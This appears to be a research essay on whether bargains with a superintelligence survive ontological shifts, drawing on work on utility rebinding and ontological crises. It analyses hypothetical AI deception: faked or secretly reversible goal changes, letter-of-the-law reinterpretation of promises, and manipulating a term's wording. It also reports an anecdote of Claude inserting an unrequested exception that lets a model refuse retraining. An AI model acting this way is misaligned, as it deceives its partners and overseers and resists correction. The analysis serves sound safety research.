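# Whether terms agreed with a superintelligence keep their meaning when its world model changes

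## What would a superintelligence be agreeing to in a bargain with humans?

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans whose goals differ from theirs. Most AI safety research is about how to avoid building such a system or how to control it. A smaller body of research is about whether humans could bargain with one, offering it something it wants in return for its agreement to, say, leave Earth alone or preserve human welfare. Both terms depend on how humans understand the world. The AI has its own understanding, which will change as it learns, and it is far from obvious that the agreement would still protect anyone after that change.

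The AI's *world model* is its internal picture of what exists and how it behaves, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of things and properties it treats as existing. A satnav's ontology includes roads, junctions and speeds, but not the people who live along the roads. An *ontological shift* is a change in an agent's ontology. Some shifts barely affect what existing words refer to. When naturalists decided that whales were mammals and not fish, sailors could still use "whale" for the same animals. Other shifts leave a word with nothing to refer to. Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things, but the oxygen theory that replaced this explanation included no such substance. The shift in physics from atoms to quantum fields falls somewhere between these cases.

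A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to maximize. Real AI systems may not contain anything this tidy, but the literature on bargains nearly always assumes a utility function. The rule has to refer to things in the agent's world model, so a change in that model can leave the rule undefined. For example, an AI built to make diamonds might learn that there are no carbon atoms of the kind its model described. An agent whose utility function becomes undefined in this way is in an *ontological crisis*. A bargain also includes a *conceded term*, which is a human concept, such as "Earth" or "welfare", that the AI agrees to respect or value as its side of the deal.

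### Why either side would bargain

Rivals with different values can often do better by agreeing than by fighting. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes two human factions racing to control the first general-purpose AI: deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about species and large animals than about the number of insects. If the welfarists remove the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, each side gets about 60 for certain.

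Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war from political science. In that model, fighting is destructive, so some division of the spoils is better for both parties than war, and they fail to agree on one only if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep to the terms. An AI whose power is growing is hard to trust because terms that suit it today will not suit it later. Goldstein excludes AIs vastly stronger than humans, on the ground that explaining how they would treat us takes no more theory of strategy than explaining how people treat ants.

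Salib and Goldstein (2026) sort AIs by power along the same lines. Humans can switch off a low-power system. A high-power system may need nothing from humans and run no risk in destroying them. Each side has a reason to deal with the other only in the wide range between these extremes. Salib and Goldstein class existing systems as low-power, but researchers have already begun small trials of deals with them. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one in which researchers let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objection to a member of the developer's staff did.

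How long would the middle last? Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a condition. An AI that cares nothing for humans will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

where x is the share of all resources that humans need to get back to that level, θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without them, and γ is the damage they could do if talks failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything. Suppose humans need a tenth of the resources and the AI can manage 95% of its output alone. Their help is then worth a twentieth, and they must be able to threaten more than another twentieth. Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that growing capability pushes θ towards 1 and γ towards 0. An AI with no use for Earth would of course leave it alone without any bargain. Mohseni grants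 this, and replies that an AI with insatiable goals does have a use for it.

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that even an AI immune to punishment would refrain from seizing everything if humans could move to a rival AI, if it expected to live off their output for a long time, or if they produced next to nothing until it paid in advance. To illustrate the second case, seizing everything might bring the AI 100 this year and 10 in each later year, because people stop making what they cannot keep, while a tax might bring it 40 every year. The AI would then prefer the tax if it valued next year's income at two thirds of this year's or more, and an AI that can back itself up should be patient. Such an AI might also commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage production.

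The bargain depends on the AI wanting something that humans make. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that the AI may leave routine work to people because its own time is worth more elsewhere. Mohseni asks whether the work is worth more than the resources needed to keep the workers, which seems the better test for a superintelligence. In the United States, horses' work no longer justified the resources needed to keep them once tractors arrived.

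Mohseni concludes that a device for binding the AI is most likely to work if humans build it while they still have leverage. This would mean, as an inference from the model rather than part of it, that humans have to write the terms early, in the vocabulary of the day, and rely on them later, when the AI's world model has had the most time to change.

### Promise, modification, merger

The simplest concession is a promise the AI keeps for instrumental reasons. Its utility function stays the same, and it keeps the promise because doing so serves its existing goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, use a two-step game to show why such a promise can fail. Alice can play Nice or Mean, and the AI promises her a reward for Nice. The AI prefers Nice with the reward given to Mean with no reward. But once Alice has played Nice, giving her the reward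 only makes the AI worse off. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. A reputation for honesty only partly helps, since an AI that can rewrite itself can cheat, then publicly change its goals to win back its partners.

That suggests a stronger concession, a *utility-function modification*: the AI changes its own goals so that it will want to keep the bargain.

AIs could go further still and merge into a single successor. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, compares two AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading means endless bargaining and enforcement. The AIs could instead build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, check it once during construction, and hand over everything they own. LessWrong, a discussion site, calls such deals "values handshakes" and gives an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. One AI wants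 to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. Both know that the first would win a war with 60% probability, so they rewrite themselves into a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs that can merge need no laws among themselves, so humans could not rely on such laws for protection, as they might have hoped to.

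When two AIs merge, each can supply a working utility function, but humans have only a phrase describing what they want, and somebody has to turn that phrase into a function.

### The weighted sum

Modification and merger can both take the same form:

U' = (1 − w)A + wH

U' is the new utility function. A scores each outcome by the AI's original goal, such as the number of paperclips. H scores each outcome by the conceded term, such as "human welfare" or "Earth left alone". The weight w ranges from 0, where the AI has conceded nothing, to 1, where it has given up its original goal.

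Adding the goals up in this way has a theoretical basis. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which holds that if the parties start from the same beliefs, an agent with a Pareto-optimal policy for them maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A lemma in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) states this result for two players, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

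The proviso about beliefs matters here because Critch and Russell prove that when the parties start from different beliefs, the weights should shift towards the party whose beliefs better fit the observations. That party would presumably be the superintelligence, so the humans' weight w might shrink under a deal that both sides thought efficient when they made it. All-or-nothing goals also cause trouble. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that is satisfied only if 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and another that needs 60% staples. A successor maximising the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly likelier to succeed and drop the other, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge.

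The size of w means nothing until the parties fix the units of A and H, as Mohseni notes of a payoff with the same structure. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. In one outcome, the AI turns everything, including Earth, into paperclips, so A = 1 and H = 0. In the other, it spares Earth and gives up a thousandth of its paperclips, so A = 0.999 and H = 1. With w at only 0.01, the first outcome scores 0.99 and the second 0.99901, so the AI spares Earth. A small w is enough when protecting what H measures lowers A only slightly.

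### The paperclip maximiser that changed its mind

Miller and colleagues open with a story in which an AI makes this kind of concession step by step. Programmers build an AI that is less intelligent than a human and cares only about the number of paperclips. It raises its own intelligence to about human level. This frightens the programmers, but they also want the fame and money, so they ask the AI what would reassure them. It considers promising to look after them but sees that its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to the programmers' desires, because its old goal is better served by surviving with divided aims than by being switched off. Later it sees that everyone else has reason to fear it too, and it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the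 programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. In the formula above, w is now two thirds. By the time the AI is superintelligent and able to turn every person into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

Why would a rational agent do this? Ordinarily it would protect its goal, since it judges any replacement by the goal it already has. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that they expect to cover most exceptions:

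- The AI expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition is decisive, and it will usually hold only if the other two do. Changing the utility function may itself be part of the behaviour that scores best by the old function. Otherwise, the AI could adopt the better behaviour and keep its function. For example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions might threaten to shoot unless the AI changes its function. By the same logic, an AI that quickly becomes the strongest agent around will probably not change its function at all.

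The AI benefits from conceding a change to its goals only if its partners can see the change and reward it. It could show them its code, or submit the code to a program that reports only its utility function. Its actions would also reveal some of its goals. But the AI does even better if it fakes the change, so its partners will look for evidence that is hard to forge.

The worst forgery is a real change that the AI has secretly arranged to reverse. Before it modifies itself, the AI plants something like a computer virus near its code, which later restores the old goal. An inspector who reads the new utility function finds nothing wrong with it. The modified AI does not want to revert, but it cannot vouch for itself because it may not know about the virus. In the story, it devotes substantial resources to searching for one, suspects that its past self has tampered with its memories, and briefly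 considers destroying itself to be safe. The possibility of such a virus makes every modification of this kind less convincing to others.

Miller and colleagues take care over whether the AI has really changed, but they never say how it represents "welfare" or "flourishing". At one point the AI rewrites the algorithm behind its utility function so that humans can follow it more easily, while the plain-language description stays the same, so one English sentence can evidently describe two different programs. They mention ontological crises once, with an AI that wants to send as many souls as possible to heaven and then learns that there is no heaven. The AI started with that goal, and they don't consider whether such a crisis could also affect the goals it adopted to please the programmers.

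### Erosion and breach

Even if the AI keeps U' exactly as agreed, with w unchanged and no virus, when its world model changes it has to work out what H refers to in the new ontology. Call this *rebinding*. A *reading* is a candidate rebinding that fits every case known when the parties made the bargain. There may be several readings, and they can differ on cases nobody had thought of.

A farmer sells a field on condition that the buyer never builds on it. If the buyer puts up a block of flats, that is a *breach*, an open failure to do what the agreement requires on any reading. If the buyer instead fills the field with two hundred parked caravans, the condition arguably still holds, but the farmer has lost the open field. This is *erosion*, where a term stops protecting the farmer even though the buyer formally keeps the agreement.

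Erosion can happen under any of the three forms of concession, though in different ways. An AI that keeps a promise only because doing so serves its goals has a motive to look for the reading under which it gives up the least. A modified AI or a merged successor may have no such motive and still adopt a reading that protects nobody. If the AI in the numerical example adopts a reading on which an Earth turned into paperclips also scores H = 1, that outcome scores 1 overall, against 0.99901 for sparing Earth, so the AI turns Earth into paperclips. The weight is still 0.01, so an inspector who checked it would find nothing wrong with it.

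None of the works above distinguishes erosion from breach in this way. Mohseni comes closest, with a result about an AI that cares about a proxy for human welfare. If the AI's nominal weight on humans is α and the proxy's fidelity is ψ, from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect, the AI bargains as if its weight were αψ/(1 − α + αψ). A nominal weight of one half on a proxy with fidelity 0.2 gives an effective weight of one sixth. Mohseni treats ψ as fixed, but in a case of erosion it would start near 1, when the humans could still have refused the bargain, and fall after that.

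## What happens to a goal when the world model it is written in is replaced?

An AI that replaces its world model needs a way to restate its goal in terms of the new one. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) was the first paper to define this problem and propose a solution. De Blanc had in mind goals that programmers give an AI, but the mathematics does not depend on where a goal came from, so it also applies to goals set by a bargain.

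De Blanc's opening example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. If the agent switches from the classical model to the quantum one, it cannot tell whether it is succeeding until something connects the new model's states to the old model's.

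### Translating the goal

The agent's goal is a utility function U over the states of its old ontology, O₀. De Blanc leaves U as it is and builds a map φ from the states of the new ontology, O₁, back to those of O₀. To value a new state, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state, then applies U to that state, so the translated goal is U∘φ.

A new state may not correspond neatly to a single old one, so φ is stochastic: it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of new state j is then an average,

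(U∘φ)(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

where φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i.

Many maps between the two models are possible. De Blanc wants a map φ that depends only on the models' structure, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should be close to a one-to-one match. The models should resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

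De Blanc considers only models with finitely many states. When the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state with probabilities given by a table Tˣ. Each state then produces an observation with probabilities given by a table A. The actions and observations are the same in the old and new models because they belong to the agent's body.

The criterion for choosing φ combines two ideas. The first is *bisimulation*, which means that each model can stand in for the other. φ translates a state in the new model into the old ontology, the old model predicts the result of an action, and a second map, φ⁻¹ (which need not be a true inverse), translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict the same observations.

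The second idea is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when they match, and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. The agent chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D adds up the divergences between matching columns of two tables. (The published formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

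U does not appear in this expression. The agent picks the map that best preserves its predictions, then uses that map to translate the goal, even if another map would preserve the goal better.

### Five squares instead of four

De Blanc tries the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five squares.

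A simple search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This was the best φ it found in ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

U gives 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others, so the translated goal gives 1 to new square 5 and 0 to the others. The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

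The same table can translate other goals, including the following two, which are not in de Blanc's paper. If the agent prefers squares further to the right and values the old squares at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new squares get 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, which seems sensible. If the agent instead values old square 2 at 1 and everything else at 0, the new squares get 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle square, which had no counterpart of its own in the old model, now has about half the value of the square the agent wanted.

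The middle square comes out half as good because of the need to predict movement, not because of anything in the original goal. If φ treated the middle square as old square 2, the old model would predict that a step left leads to the left end of the corridor, when in fact it leads to new square 2. If φ treated it as old square 3, the prediction for a step right would be wrong in the same way. Treating it as half of each avoids ruling out what really happens. Yet the agent would act on the resulting value of 0.503 as if it were a considered preference. It would give up a guaranteed place on the middle square for a 51% chance of new square 2, but not for a 50% chance.

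The right end survives because, in both models, the agent can see it and cannot walk past it. Old square 2, however, looks just like old square 3. By analogy, a conceded term probably translates better if it names something the AI needs for its own predictions than if it names a region that mattered only to humans.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. That is fair for the old squares, each of which returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result.

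The program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve. Two AIs with the same old goal and the same new physics could therefore end up with different goals if their searches started in different places. A more thorough search would help, but de Blanc says that the method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large ontologies. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms when so many philosophical problems were unsolved. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence. The choice is easy to defend in the corridor example, because every move there has a certain result. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability of that result under the translated model, which is a standard way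 to score forecasts.

### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a reference site started by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Unlike the agent in the corridor, which never has to ask what a square consists of, this agent has to ask what diamond consists of. Diamond seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms, so the example sets aside the difficulty of describing anything as complicated as human values.

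Programmers in about 1900 who knew about atoms, but not what is inside them, could use a computer of unlimited power to build an agent that considers only universes of classical atoms. Carbon is a basic type of object in all of these universes, so the utility function can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. As evidence comes in, the agent adjusts the probability it assigns to each universe.

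Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which don't match how classical atoms behave. But a universe of classical atoms could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent comes to believe this because it is the simplest explanation it can consider. It then tries to maximise the diamonds *outside* the simulation. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

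Arbital points out that this agent acts exactly like one that believes in quantum universes but values every outcome in them equally. To choose between actions a and b, an agent adds up

Σₕ P(h) [U(a, h) − U(b, h)]

over every hypothesis h about the world, where P(h) is the probability of h. If all outcomes in a quantum universe have the same utility, the bracket is zero there, however probable that universe is. Only worlds with fundamental carbon atoms affect the decision. They might have a total probability of one in a trillion, but this shrinks all the remaining terms equally and does not change which action wins. So the agent spends its effort on worlds that almost certainly do not exist.

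A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula that would produce such behaviour. It also predicts that the problem will arise well before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent thinks about wings when it designs aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry, and it may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are.

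Some current systems do a modest form of rebinding. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. The agent keeps an English description of the goal alongside a program that models the game. When it receives a reward or revises its idea of the goal, it translates the description into yes-or-no conditions on the objects it has found in the level. If the translation is wrong, the agent will eventually fail to win, and can try again. An AI reinterpreting "human welfare" would have no score to correct it. Humans might also struggle to follow what it had done. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, finds that no current system that revises itself from evidence can do all three of the following: learn quickly, keep its existing abilities and trace every change to its source.

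### Why not keep the old ontology?

A bargain that requires the AI to keep its old ontology could still fail. The classical-atoms agent, for example, loses interest in the real world even though its utility function never becomes undefined. Programmers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis* also warns that an AI that keeps using its old goals after a crisis could threaten human existence.

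A milder rule would let the AI use any world model, as long as it judged outcomes in the old terms. But the AI would still need φ to match each new state to an old description, so how much protection the old terms gave would depend on which φ it chose.

Another possibility is to define the goal by the agent's raw observations, since only these stay the same through any change of world model. De Blanc rejects this because observations are only a proxy for the outside world, and an agent may manipulate them. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to see diamonds and arranges for its webcam to show it pictures of them. Similarly, an AI that had promised footage of a thriving Earth could fake the footage even if the Earth no longer existed.

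*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) questions whether utility should depend on physics at all. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty, a utility function over physical worlds has to include a complete procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski prefers a framework that gives values directly to events such as "there is a beautiful garden here", without assuming any underlying physical world. The agent then treats tables and quarks alike, as things it infers from what it observes. According to a review published with the essay, the problem is real but the essay only hints at a solution, and Demski would still have to specify a language for the events and a rule for changing their values as evidence arrives. In a bargain, the framework seems to shift the difficulty to interpreting evidence. The AI could value "humans are doing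 well" directly, but it would still have to decide which quantum states count as evidence that they are.

### Nothing, several things or the wrong thing

The philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) divides the problem mainly by cause. The new model may be more or less detailed than the old one, or the setting may have changed while the level of detail stayed the same. For a bargain, it is more useful to ask what happens to the term, which may end up referring to nothing, split into several readings, or attach to the wrong thing.

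Pärnpuu's example of a goal that refers to nothing is an order to find the sister of someone who has no sister. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its world model with particle physics. Its utility function is written to take a list of household objects with shapes and colours, so it crashes when it receives particles instead. Some designs would keep running. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), the utility function describes the objects it is about, and the agent looks for a match in the model it has learned. If it finds none, it either fails or keeps looking.

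A crash might be relatively safe if the lost goal were the AI's only one, but in a bargain the AI usually has another. Take the AI from the earlier example, which gives human concerns a weight of 0.01 and gives up a thousandth of its paperclips to spare Earth. Suppose it comes to think that the term "Earth" has only a probability p of referring to anything, but has no such doubt about "paperclip". Sparing Earth now scores 0.98901 + 0.01p, and converting it into paperclips scores 0.99. Once p falls below about a tenth, the AI converts Earth, which would be erosion rather than breach. This calculation is an inference from the weighted-sum model and does not appear in any of the works above.

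A term splits when the new ontology contains distinctions that the old one lacked. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it finds that some carbon atoms have six and others have eight. The second kind, carbon-14, forms the same bonds but is heavier. Arbital argues that whether carbon-14 counts towards the goal is a question about values as much as physics, like whether a chimpanzee is a person.

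The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example with higher stakes. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure over time learns from relativity that time passes at different rates for different observers. It might then accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid anyone to move, perhaps depending on whose clock it uses. At 99% of the speed of light, one happy hour for a passenger takes about seven hours by the AI's clock, so an AI that counts by its own clock has reason to launch people at that speed. An AI that counts by the passengers' clocks, up to a deadline on its own clock, has reason to keep them still. At the speeds people had travelled before, the two ways of counting would have given almost the same total, so nobody would have thought to choose between them.

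Some splits are easier to resolve than others. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong says that there is sometimes one clear way to extend a concept and sometimes several. He puts changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes smaller changes in an agent's circumstances. In the blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), Bayesian Investor complains that writers on the subject usually pick cases where it is fairly obvious what humans would want. The diamond maximiser is one of those cases, except that it is less obvious whether humans would want carbon-14 to count as carbon.

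The classical-atoms agent provides the clearest case of a term attaching to the wrong thing. Its goal refers to something definite, diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and the agent has no doubt about what they are. This reading is wrong only because the programmers meant something else. A human watching the agent might see a stable goal and clear plans, and no sign that anything needed rebinding.

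### Armstrong's ranking

In 2011, Armstrong ranked the possible effects of an ontological crisis by how dangerous they would be to humans:

| Effect on the AI | Danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It can no longer understand the world | None | It cannot act effectively. This is very unlikely, because its own discoveries caused the crisis |
| Its goal becomes one that its actions cannot affect | Low | It will probably stop acting |
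| Its goal becomes alien, but its actions still affect it | Very high | It will still seek power, though humans may notice how strange its aims are |
| It keeps its old goal with a lot of noise added | Highest | Humans will find the change hard to notice |
| It keeps its old goal with a little noise added | High | Some safety measures built into the goal may still work |

The most dangerous changes in this ranking are moderate ones. Human values are complicated enough that a slightly corrupted version of them can still be disastrous, and the AI's behaviour may look normal until it has the power to act on the corrupted version.

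Commenters disputed the idea that an AI might stop. One argued that an AI whose actions hardly affected its goal would gather resources in case it found a way to affect it. Another said that an AI that cares only about moving one speck of dust by a micrometre, on a distant planet that probably does not exist, would still take over the universe in case the speck exists. The same reasoning leads the classical-atoms agent to devote itself to improbable worlds. A third commenter suggested that if the main goal stopped guiding the AI's actions, some subsystem, such as the one that manages memory, might end up controlling the AI.

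Armstrong was ranking crises that affect an AI's whole goal. If only the conceded term fails, the second row of the table is no longer reassuring. The AI's actions cannot affect the term, so the term gives it no reason to protect anyone, and it still has its original goal to pursue.

### Can an agent with a fixed prior have a crisis?

One commenter objected to Armstrong's premise. An agent's *prior* is the full set of hypotheses it can ever consider, along with the probability it gives each one before seeing any evidence. If the designers write the prior and the utility function in the same ontology, the commenter argued, the agent can never abandon that ontology. Surprising evidence would either confuse it more and more or lead it to explain what it sees in the old terms. Its utility function would still apply in both cases, so there would be no crisis.

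The classical-atoms agent fits this description, and the objection is right that its goal is always well defined. But the agent no longer makes diamonds, and the commenter accepts that a utility function of this kind may stop matching reality in the way its designers intended. So a fixed prior keeps the goal defined without ensuring that it still refers to what the designers meant. For the humans in a bargain, this may be worse than an undefined goal, because no change of ontology would prompt a review.

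A broader prior would help the agent understand the world. AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Arbital based its example, considers every computable explanation of its observations, so it could accommodate quantum physics by giving more probability to some programs and less to others. But nobody knows how to write "diamond" in terms that apply to every possible program. Arbital notes that even if a program predicted a camera's output perfectly and contained a detailed model of the world, we would have no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. Designers could write the goal in terms of a narrower prior, but that prior is likely to leave out the truth.

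A commenter on Arbital's page replied that nobody would build an AI in either way. The AI would learn what a word like "programmer" means from experience, and it could use the same learning process to identify programmers again under a new theory of physics. This is a good reply for familiar cases, since an AI that can recognise a diamond today should still be able to after discovering quarks. It is weaker for cases the AI's experience never covered, such as carbon-14 or time at nearly the speed of light.

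### How people cope

People have kept caring about their families through several revolutions in physics. LessWrong's page gives the loss of religious faith as a clear example of a human ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is severe. Someone who stops believing in God still believes in themselves, other people and ordinary matter. Switching to a world model made of particles is a much larger change, because none of those three is a basic thing in that model.

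Dai thinks most people have never made that switch. In everyday life they still treat people as basic objects and pain as something like a label attached to a person, and their values apply to these. They use physics only when they need it to improve particular predictions, then return to the everyday model, so they never have to work out which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai calls this rather clever but doubts it would still work in a future where one person may have vast numbers of copies, or where many minds have merged into one with no clear boundaries.

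People have kept their values mostly by keeping the ontology that goes with them. A superintelligence would keep the human ontology only if that ontology remained useful to it, so the human record is weaker evidence than it seems that values survive a change of world model.

Dai also raises the possibility that there may be no principled way to translate human values into physics, because evolution put the human world model together piecemeal. People would want a principled translation because they dislike arbitrary moral rules. A reader replied that the problem instead has too many solutions. If the only firm requirement is that the robot must still collect change in the house where it started, many new goals will satisfy it. Many new meanings could likewise fit a conceded term if they only had to match it in the situations where it was first used.

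## Why might a conceded term hold less well than a value the AI started with?

When several new meanings fit a conceded term, the AI will normally be the one to choose between them, because humans may not understand the new ontology well enough to take part. The AI also has to choose what its original goal comes to mean, but it has a reason to make that choice carefully. If a paperclip maximiser settled on a careless reading of "paperclip", it would end up with fewer paperclips by its present standards. A careless reading of the conceded term "Earth" would not reduce the number of paperclips, and might let the AI use the planet to make more. This comparison is an inference. The literature on ontological crises mostly covers an agent's goals in general, and does not separate the goals an agent began with from those it took on to please somebody else.

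### The cheapest reading

Suppose an AI promises to preserve Venice. It does not care about Venice, and keeps its promises only because other parties would stop dealing with it if they saw it break one. When it makes the promise, nobody can copy a city atom by atom, or record one in enough detail to rebuild it. Later the AI can do both, and its world model treats a city as a pattern that matter can take, not as a particular lump of matter. The promise now has at least three readings:

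| What the AI has to preserve | Cost to its original goal |
|---|---|
| The city itself, in its lagoon | 100 |
| An exact copy, wherever is convenient | 10 |
| A complete description from which someone could rebuild the city | 0.1 |

All three readings fit every case known when the parties made the bargain. Until then, the standing city was the only complete record of its pattern, so anything that destroyed the city also destroyed the pattern. An AI that keeps promises only to the letter will choose the third reading. It will store the pattern in a very large file and use the lagoon for something else, which takes a thousandth of the resources the first reading would.

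Readings that demand little of the AI also affect whether it keeps its word at all. Suppose it values its partners' future business at 50. If the first reading were the only one, the AI would break the promise, because keeping it would mean giving up 100. With the third reading available, it keeps the promise and comes out 49.9 ahead. An AI could therefore have a perfect record of keeping promises because it reinterprets the ones it would otherwise break.

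Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's partners would object to the second reading as a breach and take their business, worth 50, elsewhere. That reading then costs the AI 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 on average. The third costs 0.1 + 50q, where q is the chance that the partners would reject it, so the AI switches to the second reading once q passes about 0.3. It never chooses the first, which costs more than the business is worth. Objections help only while the partners can tell what the AI has done and still have something to withhold. Both conditions will probably become harder to meet as the AI grows more capable.

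### An AI that wants to keep the bargain

An AI that has modified its goals wants a high H, its score for the conceded term, as an end in itself. If it treats the meaning of H as a question of fact, like what carbon turned out to be, its original goal A has no influence on the answer. But the facts may fit several readings equally well. The AI then has to break the tie, and if A is still well defined, it gives the AI a reason to choose the reading that interferes least with A. An AI with only one goal does not face this pressure, because it has no other goal that a bad reading would serve.

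Any goal can be made easier to satisfy by reading it loosely, but an AI has reason to guard against this. A paperclip maximiser could decide that each electron is a paperclip, but that would be a disaster by the goal it held before. A modified AI has the same reason to guard H, provided that its present understanding of H rules out the less demanding reading. Where that understanding doesn't settle the question, A still gives the AI a reason to choose that reading.

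The AI might hedge by giving each reading a third of H. If H runs from 0 to 100, the real Venice scores 100 because it satisfies all three readings, a copy scores 67 because it satisfies two, and a description scores 33 because it satisfies one. The AI does best by keeping a copy when H has half the weight in its utility function, and by keeping only the description when H has a fifth. It keeps the real city only if H has more than about 73% of the weight, so at most weights hedging protects something other than what the humans had in mind.

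### Who chose the words?

Before the modification, the AI cares only about A. It knows its later self will sincerely pursue whatever H turns out to mean, so influencing the wording of H is one of its last chances to protect A.

Suppose the humans consider two wordings of a term equivalent. The AI expects the first to keep its meaning through any change of ontology, and honoring that meaning would require it to give up 100 units of value. It thinks the second has a 70% chance of collapsing into a reading that requires giving up only 0.1. The expected loss under the second wording is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 30, so the AI will press for it. The hidden virus in Miller and colleagues' story would serve the same purpose, but a thorough search might find it. Such a search wouldn't expose a badly chosen term, because the code contains exactly what the humans agreed to.

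An AI that knew its new ontology in full could adopt it at once. To foresee problems with the agreed terms, though, it needs only a rough idea of which ones might not keep their meaning. Physicists in 1900 did not have quantum mechanics, but they knew their theories had trouble explaining the light given off by hot objects. An AI could also change its ontology first and bargain afterwards, using the old vocabulary with the humans while already knowing how each term translates.

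Humans could reduce this advantage by writing the terms themselves, but the AI would still decide which drafts to accept and which weaknesses to mention. If humans asked it to help with drafting, they would have to check its work closely. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help train another model to believe that it was strongly corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct or retrain it even in extreme cases. Claude's draft included an exception nobody had requested, which let a model refuse to carry out "with its own hands" a change it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same technique had worked for other unintuitive beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude said it had most likely copied a common idea. Even so, the exception got into the training material and bore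 directly on the behaviour Lundqvist was trying to produce.

### A fixed weight can lose its force

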